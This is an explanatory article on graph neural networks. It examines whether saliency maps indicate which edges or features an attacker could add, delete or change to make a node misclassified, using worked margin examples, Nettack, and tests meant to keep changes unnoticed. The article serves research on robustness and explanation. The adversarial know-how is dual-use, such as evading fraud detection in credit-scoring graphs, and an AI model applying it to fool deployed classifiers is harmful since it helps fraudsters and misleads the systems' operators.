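# Saliency maps of graph neural networks as guides to adversarial attacks on edges and node features

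## Graph neural networks, importance maps and adversarial changes

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes, such as scientific papers, bank customers or atoms, and edges that link them. The model computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, and uses the result to classify the node or the whole graph. A saliency map, or importance map, scores how much each edge, node or feature matters to one prediction. People usually compute such maps to understand a model, but a map of which neighbours drive a prediction might also show an attacker where a small change to the graph would make that prediction wrong.

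Saliency maps could help anyone who gains by fooling a graph neural network. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters evade detection by faking connections to customers with high credit. A fraudster has thousands of possible connections to choose from, and a ready-made ranking would shorten the search. A map should help an attacker choose which links to remove, because if a prediction depends heavily on one neighbour, removing that neighbour should weaken the prediction. But the fraudsters in the example add links, and several of the best-known maps give no score to a link that does not exist yet.

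### Classifying papers by their citations

The standard setting is a citation network, in which each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Each paper has a list of its words. A few papers are labeled by topic, and the task, node classification, is to predict the topics of the rest. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if one of papers $i$ and $j$ cites the other and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ records the words in each paper, with a row for each paper and a column for each word.

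In graph classification, a model learns from many separate graphs with one label each, and it merges each graph's node representations into a single representation before classifying it. Molecules are the usual example. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) used 4,337 molecules, each labelled by whether it causes mutations in a bacterium.

Experiments often use three citation networks. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links, 1,433 word features and 7 classes; Citeseer has 3,327 papers, 4,732 links, 3,703 features and 6 classes; and PubMed has 19,717 papers, 44,338 links, 500 features and 3 classes. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses these versions, with 20 labelled papers per class for training. Other papers prepare the data differently. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad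 and Günnemann, 2018) keeps only the largest connected component of Citeseer, which has 2,110 papers, and uses Cora-ML, a different graph from Cora. Results from two papers are therefore not always directly comparable.

### The graph convolutional network

Most of the attack literature studies one model, the two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

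The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ turns each paper's long row of words into a short row of numbers. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ then mixes each paper's numbers with those of its neighbours. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $W^{(1)}$ produces one number per class. A second multiplication by $\hat{A}$ mixes in the neighbours again, and softmax converts each row into probabilities that sum to one. The entry $Z_{vc}$ is the model's probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. Training adjusts the two weight matrices to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of $-\ln Z_{v,y_v}$ over the labelled nodes $v$ with true class $y_v$.

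The matrix $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. Every node first gets a link to itself, so that its own features count, which gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$. Then comes degree normalisation. Write $\tilde{d}_i$ for the number of neighbours of node $i$ plus one; the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}}$$

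If a paper has three neighbours, then $\tilde{d}=4$ and its own features enter with weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other links enters with weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 2}\approx 0.35$, while one with 99 links enters with only $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 100}=0.05$. Adding a fourth neighbour lowers the paper's own weight to 1/5 and that of the neighbour with no other links to about 0.32. An added edge therefore brings in a new neighbour's features and reduces the weight of all the others, while deleting an edge removes a neighbour's features and increases the weight of those that remain.

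Each layer multiplies by $\hat{A}$ once, so two layers carry information over only two steps. The words in a paper three citations away therefore have no effect on the prediction. An edge between that paper and one two steps away can still have a faint effect, because it changes the nearer paper's degree, which enters $\hat{A}$. The two-step limit reduces how much of the graph an explanation has to cover, but it restricts an attacker less, because an attacker can change which papers are neighbours. The average paper in Cora has about four neighbours. An attacker who can alter only that paper's own links has about four edges to delete and roughly 2,700 to add, and each added edge brings a new node and its neighbours within two steps.

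Mixing in the neighbours helps because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class or similar features is called homophily, and it makes neighbours a good source of evidence when a paper's own words are ambiguous. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of about 0.56 for a two-layer network that ignores the links and about 0.80 for a two-layer GCN.

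The same reliance is a weakness. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the Jaccard similarity between linked papers before and after attacks. This is the number of words two papers share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. The attacks tended to link the target to papers unlike it. In one case, Nettack, the attack algorithm of Zügner and colleagues, deleted the link between the target and one of its three neighbours, which had a similarity of 0.113, and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

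### Ways of scoring importance

Let $F(A,X)$ stand for the number under study, which may be the probability of the predicted class at the target node (the node whose prediction somebody wants to explain or attack) or the loss at that node. The simplest saliency map is the gradient map, made of the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{ij}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial F}{\partial X_{ui}}$$

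for every pair of nodes $i,j$ and for every feature $i$ of every node $u$. One backward pass through the model yields all of them. The derivative exists where the entry is 0 just as it does where the entry is 1, so a gradient map scores existing edges, absent edges and features alike. If $F$ is the probability of the predicted class, a strongly negative derivative at an absent edge suggests that adding the edge would hurt the prediction. In an undirected graph one edge occupies two entries of $A$, and its effect combines both. Ying and colleagues used the gradient of the loss as a baseline and thought little of it, because a derivative describes a tiny change and an edge is either there or not.

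Integrated gradients replace the single derivative with an average along a path. The method, which Wu and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Sundararajan and others, needs a baseline input $x'$, for instance a black image, and compares it with the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, one averages the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points on the path. If the baseline is an empty graph, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every absent edge, so every absent edge scores zero, even if adding it would change the model's output. Wu and colleagues therefore use an all-zero matrix as the baseline for scoring deletions and an all-one matrix, which represents a fully connected graph, for scoring additions. They do the same for features. With both baselines, integrated gradients can score additions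 and deletions, as the gradient map does.

The remaining methods are explainers, separate procedures that search for the part of a graph behind a prediction. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, starts from the idea that a small piece of the neighbourhood should be enough to reproduce the prediction. It looks for the subgraph $G_S$ and features $X_S$ that have the most mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

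$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model is fixed, so the first term is a constant, and what remains is to find the subgraph that leaves the model least uncertain. There are far too many subgraphs to try one by one. GNNExplainer instead attaches an adjustable number $M_{ij}$ to each edge, uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1, multiplies the result into the adjacency matrix entry by entry (the sign $\odot$), and improves the numbers by gradient descent:

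$$\min_M\; -\log P\left(Y=\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class that the explanation concerns. Penalty terms keep the mask small and push its values towards 0 or 1, and a threshold then removes the low ones. A second mask selects features. It has one entry per feature for the whole explanation, so it can single out the word "Bayesian" as important but not the neighbour in which that word matters.

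GNNExplainer multiplies $A$ by a mask, so it never scores absent edges, which are zeros in $A$. Its objective also rewards edges that are enough to keep the prediction, but deleting those edges may not change it. For example, if either of two neighbours is enough to produce the predicted class, the size penalty encourages the explainer to keep the edge to one and drop the edge to the other. An attacker who deleted the kept edge would not change the prediction.

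GNNExplainer has to run its optimisation afresh for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, objected to the cost and proposed PGExplainer, which trains a small neural network once and then reuses it. For a prediction at node $v$, this network reads the GNN's own representations $\mathbf{z}$ of the two ends of an edge and of the target, and outputs a score:

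$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\left([\mathbf{z}_i;\mathbf{z}_j;\mathbf{z}_v]\right)$$

For graph classification there is no target node and the $\mathbf{z}_v$ drops out. To train the network, PGExplainer draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes a soft version of "keep" or "drop":

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

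The smaller the temperature $\tau$, the closer $\hat{e}_{ij}$ comes to 0 or 1. Training adjusts the network until the GNN, given only the sampled edges, repeats its original predictions across many nodes or graphs. PGExplainer scores only existing edges. Luo and colleagues left features out because they considered explaining them much the same problem as in other neural networks. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) likewise describes PGExplainer as a method for graph structure only. The trained network would return a score for a pair of unlinked nodes, but its training covers no such pairs, so there is little reason to trust that score.

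SubgraphX comes from a different complaint. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, point out that the top edges of a mask may lie scattered about the graph, and that scores for single edges miss what edges do in combination. SubgraphX considers only connected subgraphs. It begins with the whole input graph and removes one node at a time until the subgraph is small enough, and it repeats this many times with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that returns to branches that have scored well and tries some that it has seldom visited. The score of a subgraph $G_i$ is its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory:

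$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P\setminus\{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\left[f(S\cup\{G_i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

The set $P$ of players contains the subgraph as a single player and every node outside it. The bracket is the gain in the model's output $f$ when the subgraph joins a group $S$ of other nodes, and the sum averages that gain over all possible groups. Since there are too many groups to evaluate, SubgraphX samples some at random and ignores nodes beyond the reach of the GNN's layers. It returns one subgraph of the existing graph. It does not rank the edges inside that subgraph or any absent edges, and it does not score node features.

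| Method | Existing edges | Absent edges | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | yes | yes | yes, for each node |
| Integrated gradients | yes, from an all-zero baseline | yes, from an all-one baseline | yes, for each node |
| GNNExplainer | yes | no | yes, one score per feature for the whole explanation |
| PGExplainer | yes | no | no |
| SubgraphX | only as parts of a connected subgraph | no | no |

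Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, list other families of explanation methods. Decomposition methods split the model's output into contributions from parts of the input, and surrogate methods fit a simpler model around one prediction. Counterfactual methods look for a smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction, so a counterfactual explanation differs from an adversarial attack only in its purpose.

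These maps are usually tested on whether they recover a known pattern that determines the labels. Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes, labeled each node by its position in a house, and checked whether an explainer gave high scores to the edges of the house. GNNExplainer beat the alternatives, including a gradient map, by 17.1% on average over four graphs of this general kind. This is decent evidence that GNNExplainer finds the pattern behind a label, but not evidence about attacks, because the test never changes the graph to see whether the prediction changes.

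Li and colleagues made small changes to the edges that drastically altered PGExplainer's explanations but left the prediction unchanged. The same changes also disrupted the explanations from GNNExplainer and SubgraphX. A map therefore describes one exact graph, and an attacker who plans to make five changes in a row would be unwise to choose all five from a map of the original graph.

### Changes to the graph and the people who make them

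An adversarial attack replaces the graph $(A,X)$ with a slightly different graph $(A',X')$ on which the model errs. Edge insertion turns a 0 in $A$ into a 1, edge deletion turns a 1 into a 0, and a feature change alters an entry of $X$. (Attackers can also insert fake nodes.) A budget $\Delta$ limits the number of changes. In the version of Zügner and colleagues,

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

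so that one word or one link costs one unit. They also separate the target from the nodes that the attacker controls. In a direct attack the attacker controls the target itself. In an influencer attack the attacker can manipulate only other nodes and has to reach the target through the links between them.

Many studies allow only some changes to edges and node features. *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (Fan, Jin and colleagues, 2021) allows only new edges at the target, because adding a fake connection on a social network is much easier than removing a real one or rewriting somebody's profile. In that setting, a GNNExplainer mask contains none of the edges the attacker could add, so any help it gives is indirect.

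An evasion attack changes the graph after training, while the model stays fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph before the model trains or retrains on it, so the weights change too. Poisoning is harder to plan because the attacker has to anticipate the result of training. But Zügner and colleagues argue that it is the realistic case for graphs such as citation networks, where the unlabelled nodes are already part of the graph during training. A saliency map is computed from one fixed set of weights, so it applies directly to evasion, but to poisoning only as far as the retrained model resembles the old one.

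The words "targeted" and "untargeted" have two meanings in this literature, so readers need to check how each paper uses them. For Jin and colleagues, a targeted attack on node classification aims at a few chosen nodes, and an untargeted one aims at the model's overall accuracy. For Wu and colleagues, both kinds aim at a single node. The targeted attack tries to get it assigned to a particular wrong class, while any wrong class will do for the untargeted attack. Jin and colleagues use the words in roughly this second sense for graph classification.

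Attackers also differ in what they know. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the training data and the labels. A grey-box attacker lacks the parameters but has the training labels, and can use them to train a surrogate model on which to plan the attack. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor training labels but can see the graph and query the model for its outputs. This access limits which saliency maps an attacker can compute. Gradients, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer all need derivatives computed through the model, so they require white-box access or a surrogate. SubgraphX mostly needs the model's output on many altered graphs, which a black-box attacker could in principle obtain with enough queries.

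### Staying unnoticed

Nobody can check a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, so researchers need a formal criterion for whether an altered graph still looks normal. One such criterion is a budget that limits the number of changes. Zügner and colleagues thought the budget insufficient and added two tests.

The first protects the degree distribution, which is the number of nodes with one link, two links, and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, in which the probability of degree $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. The test fits $\alpha$ to the original graph, to the changed graph and to the two combined, then uses a likelihood ratio to check whether one law fits both graphs about as well as two separate laws. The attacker may make a change only if the test statistic stays below about 0.004, a threshold so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail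 95% of the time.

The second test concerns words. Deleting a word from a paper is always allowed. Adding word $i$ to paper $u$ is allowed only if the word already keeps company with the paper's existing words $S_u$ elsewhere in the data:

$$p(i\mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma$$

where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in some paper, $d_j$ is the number of words that occur together with $j$, and $\sigma$ is here a threshold. Dividing by $d_j$ means that company with very common words counts for little.

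Neither test compares the two nodes that a new edge connects. A link between two papers with no words in common can pass both, although a simple Jaccard similarity check would detect it.

### Measuring the damage

The classification margin of a node is the probability that the model gives to the true class minus the probability of the strongest other class:

$$m_v = Z_{v,y_v} - \max_{c\neq y_v} Z_{v,c}$$

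The margin is positive when the model classifies a node correctly and negative when it does not. A node with margin 0.9 is hard to attack, while almost any change, even a random one, may be enough to get a node with margin 0.02 misclassified. The choice of target nodes can therefore determine how effective an attack appears. To account for this, Zügner and colleagues selected the 10 correctly classified test nodes with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest and 20 others at random.

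The misclassification rate is the share of nodes that the model gets wrong after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim. The two rates are the same if the model classified all the targets correctly beforehand and the attacker will accept any wrong class. They can differ if some nodes were already misclassified, or if the attacker wants one particular class, because a node assigned to another wrong class counts as misclassified but not as a success. Both rates are hard to interpret without the attack budget and the result of random changes on the same nodes.

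## What the mathematics says about importance and vulnerability

One approximation explains both why a gradient map can serve as an explanation and why it can guide an attack. Sun, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?*, start from the model's score $p_c(A)$ for class $c$ at the target, with the features and weights held fixed. Write $J$ for the gradient map of that score over the adjacency matrix:

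$$J = \frac{\partial p_c(A)}{\partial A}$$

If somebody adds a matrix of small changes $\Delta A$ to the adjacency matrix, the new score is approximately

$$p_c(A+\Delta A) \approx p_c(A) + \langle \Delta A, J\rangle, \qquad \langle \Delta A, J\rangle = \sum_{i,j}\Delta A_{ij}\,J_{ij}$$

If no entry may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest increase in the sum comes from moving every entry by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its derivative, $\Delta A = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(J)$, because each entry adds its own term. Moving every entry the other way gives the largest decrease. A large positive $J_{ij}$ therefore helps explain the prediction by marking an entry that supports the class, and an attacker would want to reduce that same entry. Attacks on image classifiers have long used this step, called the fast gradient sign method.

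A pixel can become slightly darker, but a citation cannot become slightly weaker. An existing edge can only go from 1 to 0 and an absent edge only from 0 to 1, so flipping the pair $(i,j)$ changes the entry by $1-2A_{ij}$, which is $-1$ for an existing edge and $+1$ for an absent one. The estimated effect of the flip on the score is

$$(1-2A_{ij})\,J_{ij}$$

In an undirected graph, the derivative for an edge is $J_{ij}+J_{ji}$ instead of $J_{ij}$. A flip hurts the prediction if the edge exists and its derivative is positive, or if the edge is absent and its derivative is negative. An existing edge with a strongly negative derivative is useless to an attacker. Increasing its weight would hurt the prediction, but an unweighted graph does not allow that, and deleting the edge would help the prediction.

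If the score were exactly linear in $A$, an attacker with a budget of $k$ changes could do no better than the $k$ most damaging flips in this ranking. But graph neural networks are not linear in $A$, many maps cover only part of $A$, and a fall in the score does not always change the predicted class.

### A target with three neighbours

All of this appears in a model much simpler than a GCN. Let each node have a score for how strongly its own features favour the correct class over its rival, and let the target's margin be the mean of its own score and its neighbours' scores. This margin is a difference of scores before softmax, so it can exceed 1, but the model still classifies the target correctly when the margin is positive.

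The target's own score is 1. Its neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$ have scores 3, 1 and $-1$, so the margin is $(1+3+1-1)/4 = 1$. To differentiate, give each edge a weight $w_j$, which is 1 for the three existing edges and 0 for absent ones. With $s_0$ for the target's own score and $s_j$ for that of node $j$,

$$m = \frac{s_0+\sum_j w_j s_j}{1+\sum_j w_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial w_j} = \frac{s_j - m}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

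The derivative depends on how far a node's score is from the current margin. Node $b$ favours the correct class, but its score equals the mean, so its gradient is zero. A fourth node, $d$, has no link to the target and a score of $-5$.

| Node | Score | Possible flip | Gradient | Estimated new margin | Exact new margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | delete | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| $b$ | 1 | delete | 0 | 1 | 1 |
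| $c$ | −1 | delete | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| $d$ | −5 | add | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Node $a$ is the most important neighbour by any sensible definition, and deleting its edge does more damage than deleting any other, but the prediction does not change. No set of deletions can make the margin negative. The lowest margin an attacker can reach this way comes from leaving only $c$, which gives $(1-1)/2 = 0$. However, an attacker can flip the prediction by adding a single edge to $d$.

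Changing features has less effect here. If a changed word lowers one node's score by one unit, the margin falls by 0.25, so the attacker needs more than four such changes to match the effect of one link to $d$. Wu and colleagues explain that, in general, adding or deleting an edge affects every feature dimension in the mixing step, whereas changing a feature affects only one, and the other neighbours can outweigh that change.

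Feature gradients do have an advantage in accuracy. Zügner and colleagues plan their attack on a GCN without the ReLU, in which the scores before softmax are $\hat{A}^2XW$ with a single weight matrix $W$. For a target $v$, its current class $c$ and a fixed rival class $c'$, the derivative of the margin with respect to feature $i$ of node $u$ is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\left(W_{ic}-W_{ic'}\right)$$

The first factor, which is closely related to the chance that a two-step random walk from $v$ ends at $u$, measures how much of $u$'s features reaches the target. The second measures how much the word favours one class over the other. The expression does not depend on $X$, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing a feature from 0 to 1, and the effects of several feature changes add up. The edge gradients of the same model are only approximate, because $A$ enters through a square and through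 the degrees.

### Edges that are not there

An explanation mask over existing edges would list $a$ but could not list $d$. This omission is not a flaw in the explanation, since $d$ plays no part in the original prediction. Sun and colleagues make the limit precise by writing every altered graph as the original graph minus some selected existing edges plus some selected absent ones. They point out that GNNExplainer corresponds to the case in which no absent edges are selected. Their own system searches over both selections, either to preserve a prediction or to change it.

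Gradients do not have this limit, but an attacker can impose it to save memory. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes GradArgmax, an early gradient attack that computes derivatives only for connected pairs and can therefore only delete edges. This saves a lot of memory, since a full gradient matrix for PubMed has about 389 million entries. But in the example above, GradArgmax would try $a$ and $b$ and never get the target misclassified.

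There is also a theoretical argument that additions should beat deletions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, consider a target with $n_1$ neighbours of its own class and a smaller number $n_2$ of another class, and take the model's confidence to be $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. An attacker can add a link of weight $\delta$ to a node of the other class or reduce the weight of a link to the target's own class by $\delta$. The resulting confidences are

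$$p_{\text{add}} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta}, \qquad p_{\text{reduce}} = \frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}$$

and their difference is

$$p_{\text{add}} - p_{\text{reduce}} = \frac{\delta\,(n_2-n_1+\delta)}{(n_1+n_2)^2-\delta^2}$$

For a tiny $\delta$ this is negative, so adding a link does more harm than weakening one. The two derivatives have the ratio $n_1 : n_2$. With three neighbours of one class and one of the other, the gradient for an added link is three times the gradient for a weakened one. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who follows gradients will mostly add links between classes.

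The advantage of adding over deleting shrinks for whole edges. With $\delta=1$ and the same four neighbours, adding a link leaves a confidence of 0.60 and deleting one leaves 0.67. With two neighbours in one class and one in the other, both leave 0.50. The argument also assumes that all nodes of a class count equally. In the worked example, if the only node available for a new link had a score of $-1$, adding it would leave a margin of 0.6, and deleting $a$ would be the better attack. Additions are strong mainly because the attacker has so many to choose from. A Cora target could link to thousands of papers, and at least one of them is probably as extreme as $d$.

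### A flip is a large step

A derivative describes how a function behaves near the current input value, but a flip moves the input to the other end of its range. Wu and colleagues give the example $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The gradient at $x=0$ is taken to be 0, yet moving to $x=1$ raises the output by 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at $x=2$ is 0, although returning to $x=0$ would remove the whole output. Both cases can occur in a GCN because it has a ReLU between its two rounds of mixing. For example, a hidden unit that is switched off contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a new neighbour would switch it on.

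With continuous inputs, an attacker whose step overshoots can take a shorter one. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that an edge flip has a fixed length, so following the gradient does not guarantee an increase in the attacker's objective.

In the averaging example, let $D$ be the number of neighbours plus one. The exact effect of adding an edge is the gradient estimate times $D/(D+1)$, and the exact effect of deleting one is the estimate times $D/(D-1)$. The gradient therefore overstates the effect of additions and understates that of deletions, so it can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the best absent node had a score of $-1.2$. Its gradient would be $-0.55$, a larger estimated effect than the 0.5 for deleting $a$. But adding the node would leave a margin of 0.56, while deleting $a$ would leave 0.33. For a target with 100 neighbours, the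 error is about 1%. For a target with one neighbour, deleting that neighbour has twice the estimated effect. Gradients are therefore least accurate for nodes with few links, which are common in citation networks.

The sign of the gradient is always right in this example, but not always in trained networks, because the ReLU, the second round of mixing and the square roots in the degree normalisation make the function more nonlinear. Zügner and colleagues plotted the loss as an entry of $A$ moved between 0 and 1 and found cases in which the gradient and the actual change had opposite signs. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases more widely. Using a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML, it sampled possible edges at each node and compared the gradient with the loss after a real flip. It found several mismatches for every node, both with cross-entropy and with a margin-based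 loss. This result does not give the share of flips for which the gradient is wrong, which an attacker would need to know.

Some models allow an exact calculation instead. In the model without ReLU, Zügner and colleagues need only one row of $\hat{A}^2$, whose entries are

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v\,\tilde{d}_u}}\sum_k \frac{\tilde{A}_{vk}\,\tilde{A}_{ku}}{\tilde{d}_k}$$

Each term of the sum represents a two-step route from $v$ to $u$ through $k$, and routes through well-connected nodes count for less. Flipping the edge between $m$ and $n$ changes only the terms for $k=m$ and $k=n$ and, if $v$ or $u$ is one of the two nodes, the factor in front of the sum. Nettack can therefore update an entry in constant time and score a flip by its exact effect on the simplified model. The remaining error comes from the difference between the simplified model and the real one.

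### Averaging the gradient along the way

When the gradient changes between 0 and 1, the obvious repair is to average it over the whole interval. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, do this for one edge at a time:

$$g_{uv} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uv}}\,dA_{uv} \approx \lambda\sum_{s=1}^{1/\lambda}\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uv}}\right|_{A_{uv}=s\lambda}$$

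Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the attacker's loss and $\lambda$ is the spacing of the sample points. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals the loss with the edge minus the loss without it. In the worked example, the gradient for the edge to $a$ is 0.5 when the edge is whole and grows to 0.89 as the edge disappears. Its average is 0.67, which equals the drop in the margin. An attacker could get the same number by running the model twice, once with the edge and once without. The integral can still take less computation, because one backward pass gives gradients for a batch of edges.

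Integrating the gradient for every possible edge would take too much computation, so Liu, Luo and colleagues first discard all flips whose ordinary gradient has the wrong sign and then keep only those with the largest gradients. As a result, they never integrate along the edges for which the ordinary gradient was most misleading. They also found that averaging along an edge cannot remove the error caused by the surrogate model's random starting weights. When they retrained the surrogate 500 times from different starting weights, the gradient of one edge averaged about 0.004 and that of another about 0.007. Attacking the second edge was more effective, but the two distributions overlapped, so a single surrogate could rank the first edge higher.

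Standard integrated gradients instead move all the entries from the baseline to the input together. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. If the input and baseline differ in a single entry, that entry gets the whole difference, which is the exact effect of flipping it. If they differ in many entries, the method divides the difference among them, and an entry's share need not equal the effect of changing it alone.

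With inputs of 0 or 1, the function $f = x_1x_2$ is 1 only if both inputs are present. On the straight path from the baseline $(0,0)$ to the point $(1,1)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha$, which averages 0.5. Each input therefore gets an attribution of 0.5, although removing either one reduces the output to 0. The function $f = x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ is 1 if at least one input is present. Each input again gets 0.5, but removing one of them leaves the output at 1.

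| Function at $(1,1)$ | Gradient for each input | Integrated gradient for each input | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ (both needed) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ (either enough) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Integrated gradients give both inputs a score of 0.5 in both cases, although the cases are opposites for an attacker who can make only one deletion. Shapley values, which SubgraphX uses in another form, give the same scores. The plain gradient happens to give the exact effect of a deletion in both cases, because each function is linear in either input when the other is held fixed.

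Sundararajan and colleagues discuss an even starker case, with inputs that are not limited to 0 and 1. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, even though setting $x_2$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. They do not treat this as a defect, because they were asking how to divide the credit, and they call the choice between this answer and equal shares somewhat subjective.

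The worked example shows the same gap. If the edges to $a$, $b$ and $c$ grow from 0 to 1 together, the integrated gradient for $a$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 4\approx 0.92$. The plain gradient is 0.5 and the true effect of deletion is 0.67, so the integrated gradient replaces an underestimate with a somewhat larger overestimate. The estimates may be worse for added edges, for which Wu and colleagues use a fully connected graph as the baseline. Halfway along the path from that baseline, a Cora target with three neighbours would still have a total link weight of about 1,350, so most of the average comes from graphs in which any single link has little effect.

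Wu and colleagues compared the scores around one target node with the effects of removing edges one at a time. Integrated gradients, computed with 20 steps along the path, matched those effects much better than plain gradients did. One neighbourhood is weak evidence, but it suggests that the ReLU problem can be worse than the problem of changing all the inputs together.

### Three meanings of "important"

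People call an edge "important" in three different senses. It may account for a good part of the score compared with some baseline. The score may be sensitive to it, meaning that a small change in the edge's weight changes the score quickly. Or changing the edge may flip the prediction. In the worked example, $a$ is important in the first sense. The score is as sensitive to $c$ as to $a$, since the gradients differ only in sign, but deleting $c$ makes the correct prediction safer. Only changing $d$ flips the prediction, although $d$ contributes nothing to the original score.

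Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs, and the result depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that all of them rest on assumptions. It cites a proof by Bilodeau and others that no such method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. It also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An attacker who uses one method to pick the most important edges might well have picked different edges with another.

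Sarpong and Commey also separate attribution from the effect of an intervention, which is what would happen if someone changed the input. Attackers care about this effect. Wu and colleagues measured it, though only for deletions, when they removed edges one by one and called the result the ground truth for importance.

Moving from sensitivity to a flip requires the margin. If $m$ is the difference between the probabilities of the top two classes, the first-order condition for a flip is

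$$m + \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij} < 0$$

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) derives this condition for an unusual attack, which aims to distort a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels. The attack therefore looks for edges that have a strong effect but would not flip a label. The condition also explains why the same gradient can be enough to change the label of a node with a small margin but not that of a node with a large one.

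Because the condition relies on the gradient, it has the same errors. In the worked example, an absent node with a score of $-3.5$ has an estimated new margin of $-0.125$, which would be a flip, but the exact margin is 0.1. Only nodes with scores below $-4$ flip the target. Using probabilities adds an error in the other direction, because softmax is nearly flat when the model is confident. If the scores of two classes before softmax differ by 8, the model gives the first a probability of 0.9997. Extrapolating from the slope at that point suggests that the score difference has to fall by about 1,500 to make the classes equal, when a fall of 8 is enough. A list of "flipping edges" computed from probabilities could thus be empty for a confident prediction that one edge would overturn. Using the scores before softmax avoids this particular error.

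### Several changes at once

Most attackers have a budget of more than one flip, and the effects of flips are not additive. In the worked example, deleting $b$ alone leaves the margin unchanged, but deleting it after $a$ lowers the margin from 0.33 to 0. If $b$ had a score of 0.9 instead of 1, deleting it alone would raise the margin from 0.975 to 1, while deleting it after $a$ would lower the margin from 0.3 to 0.

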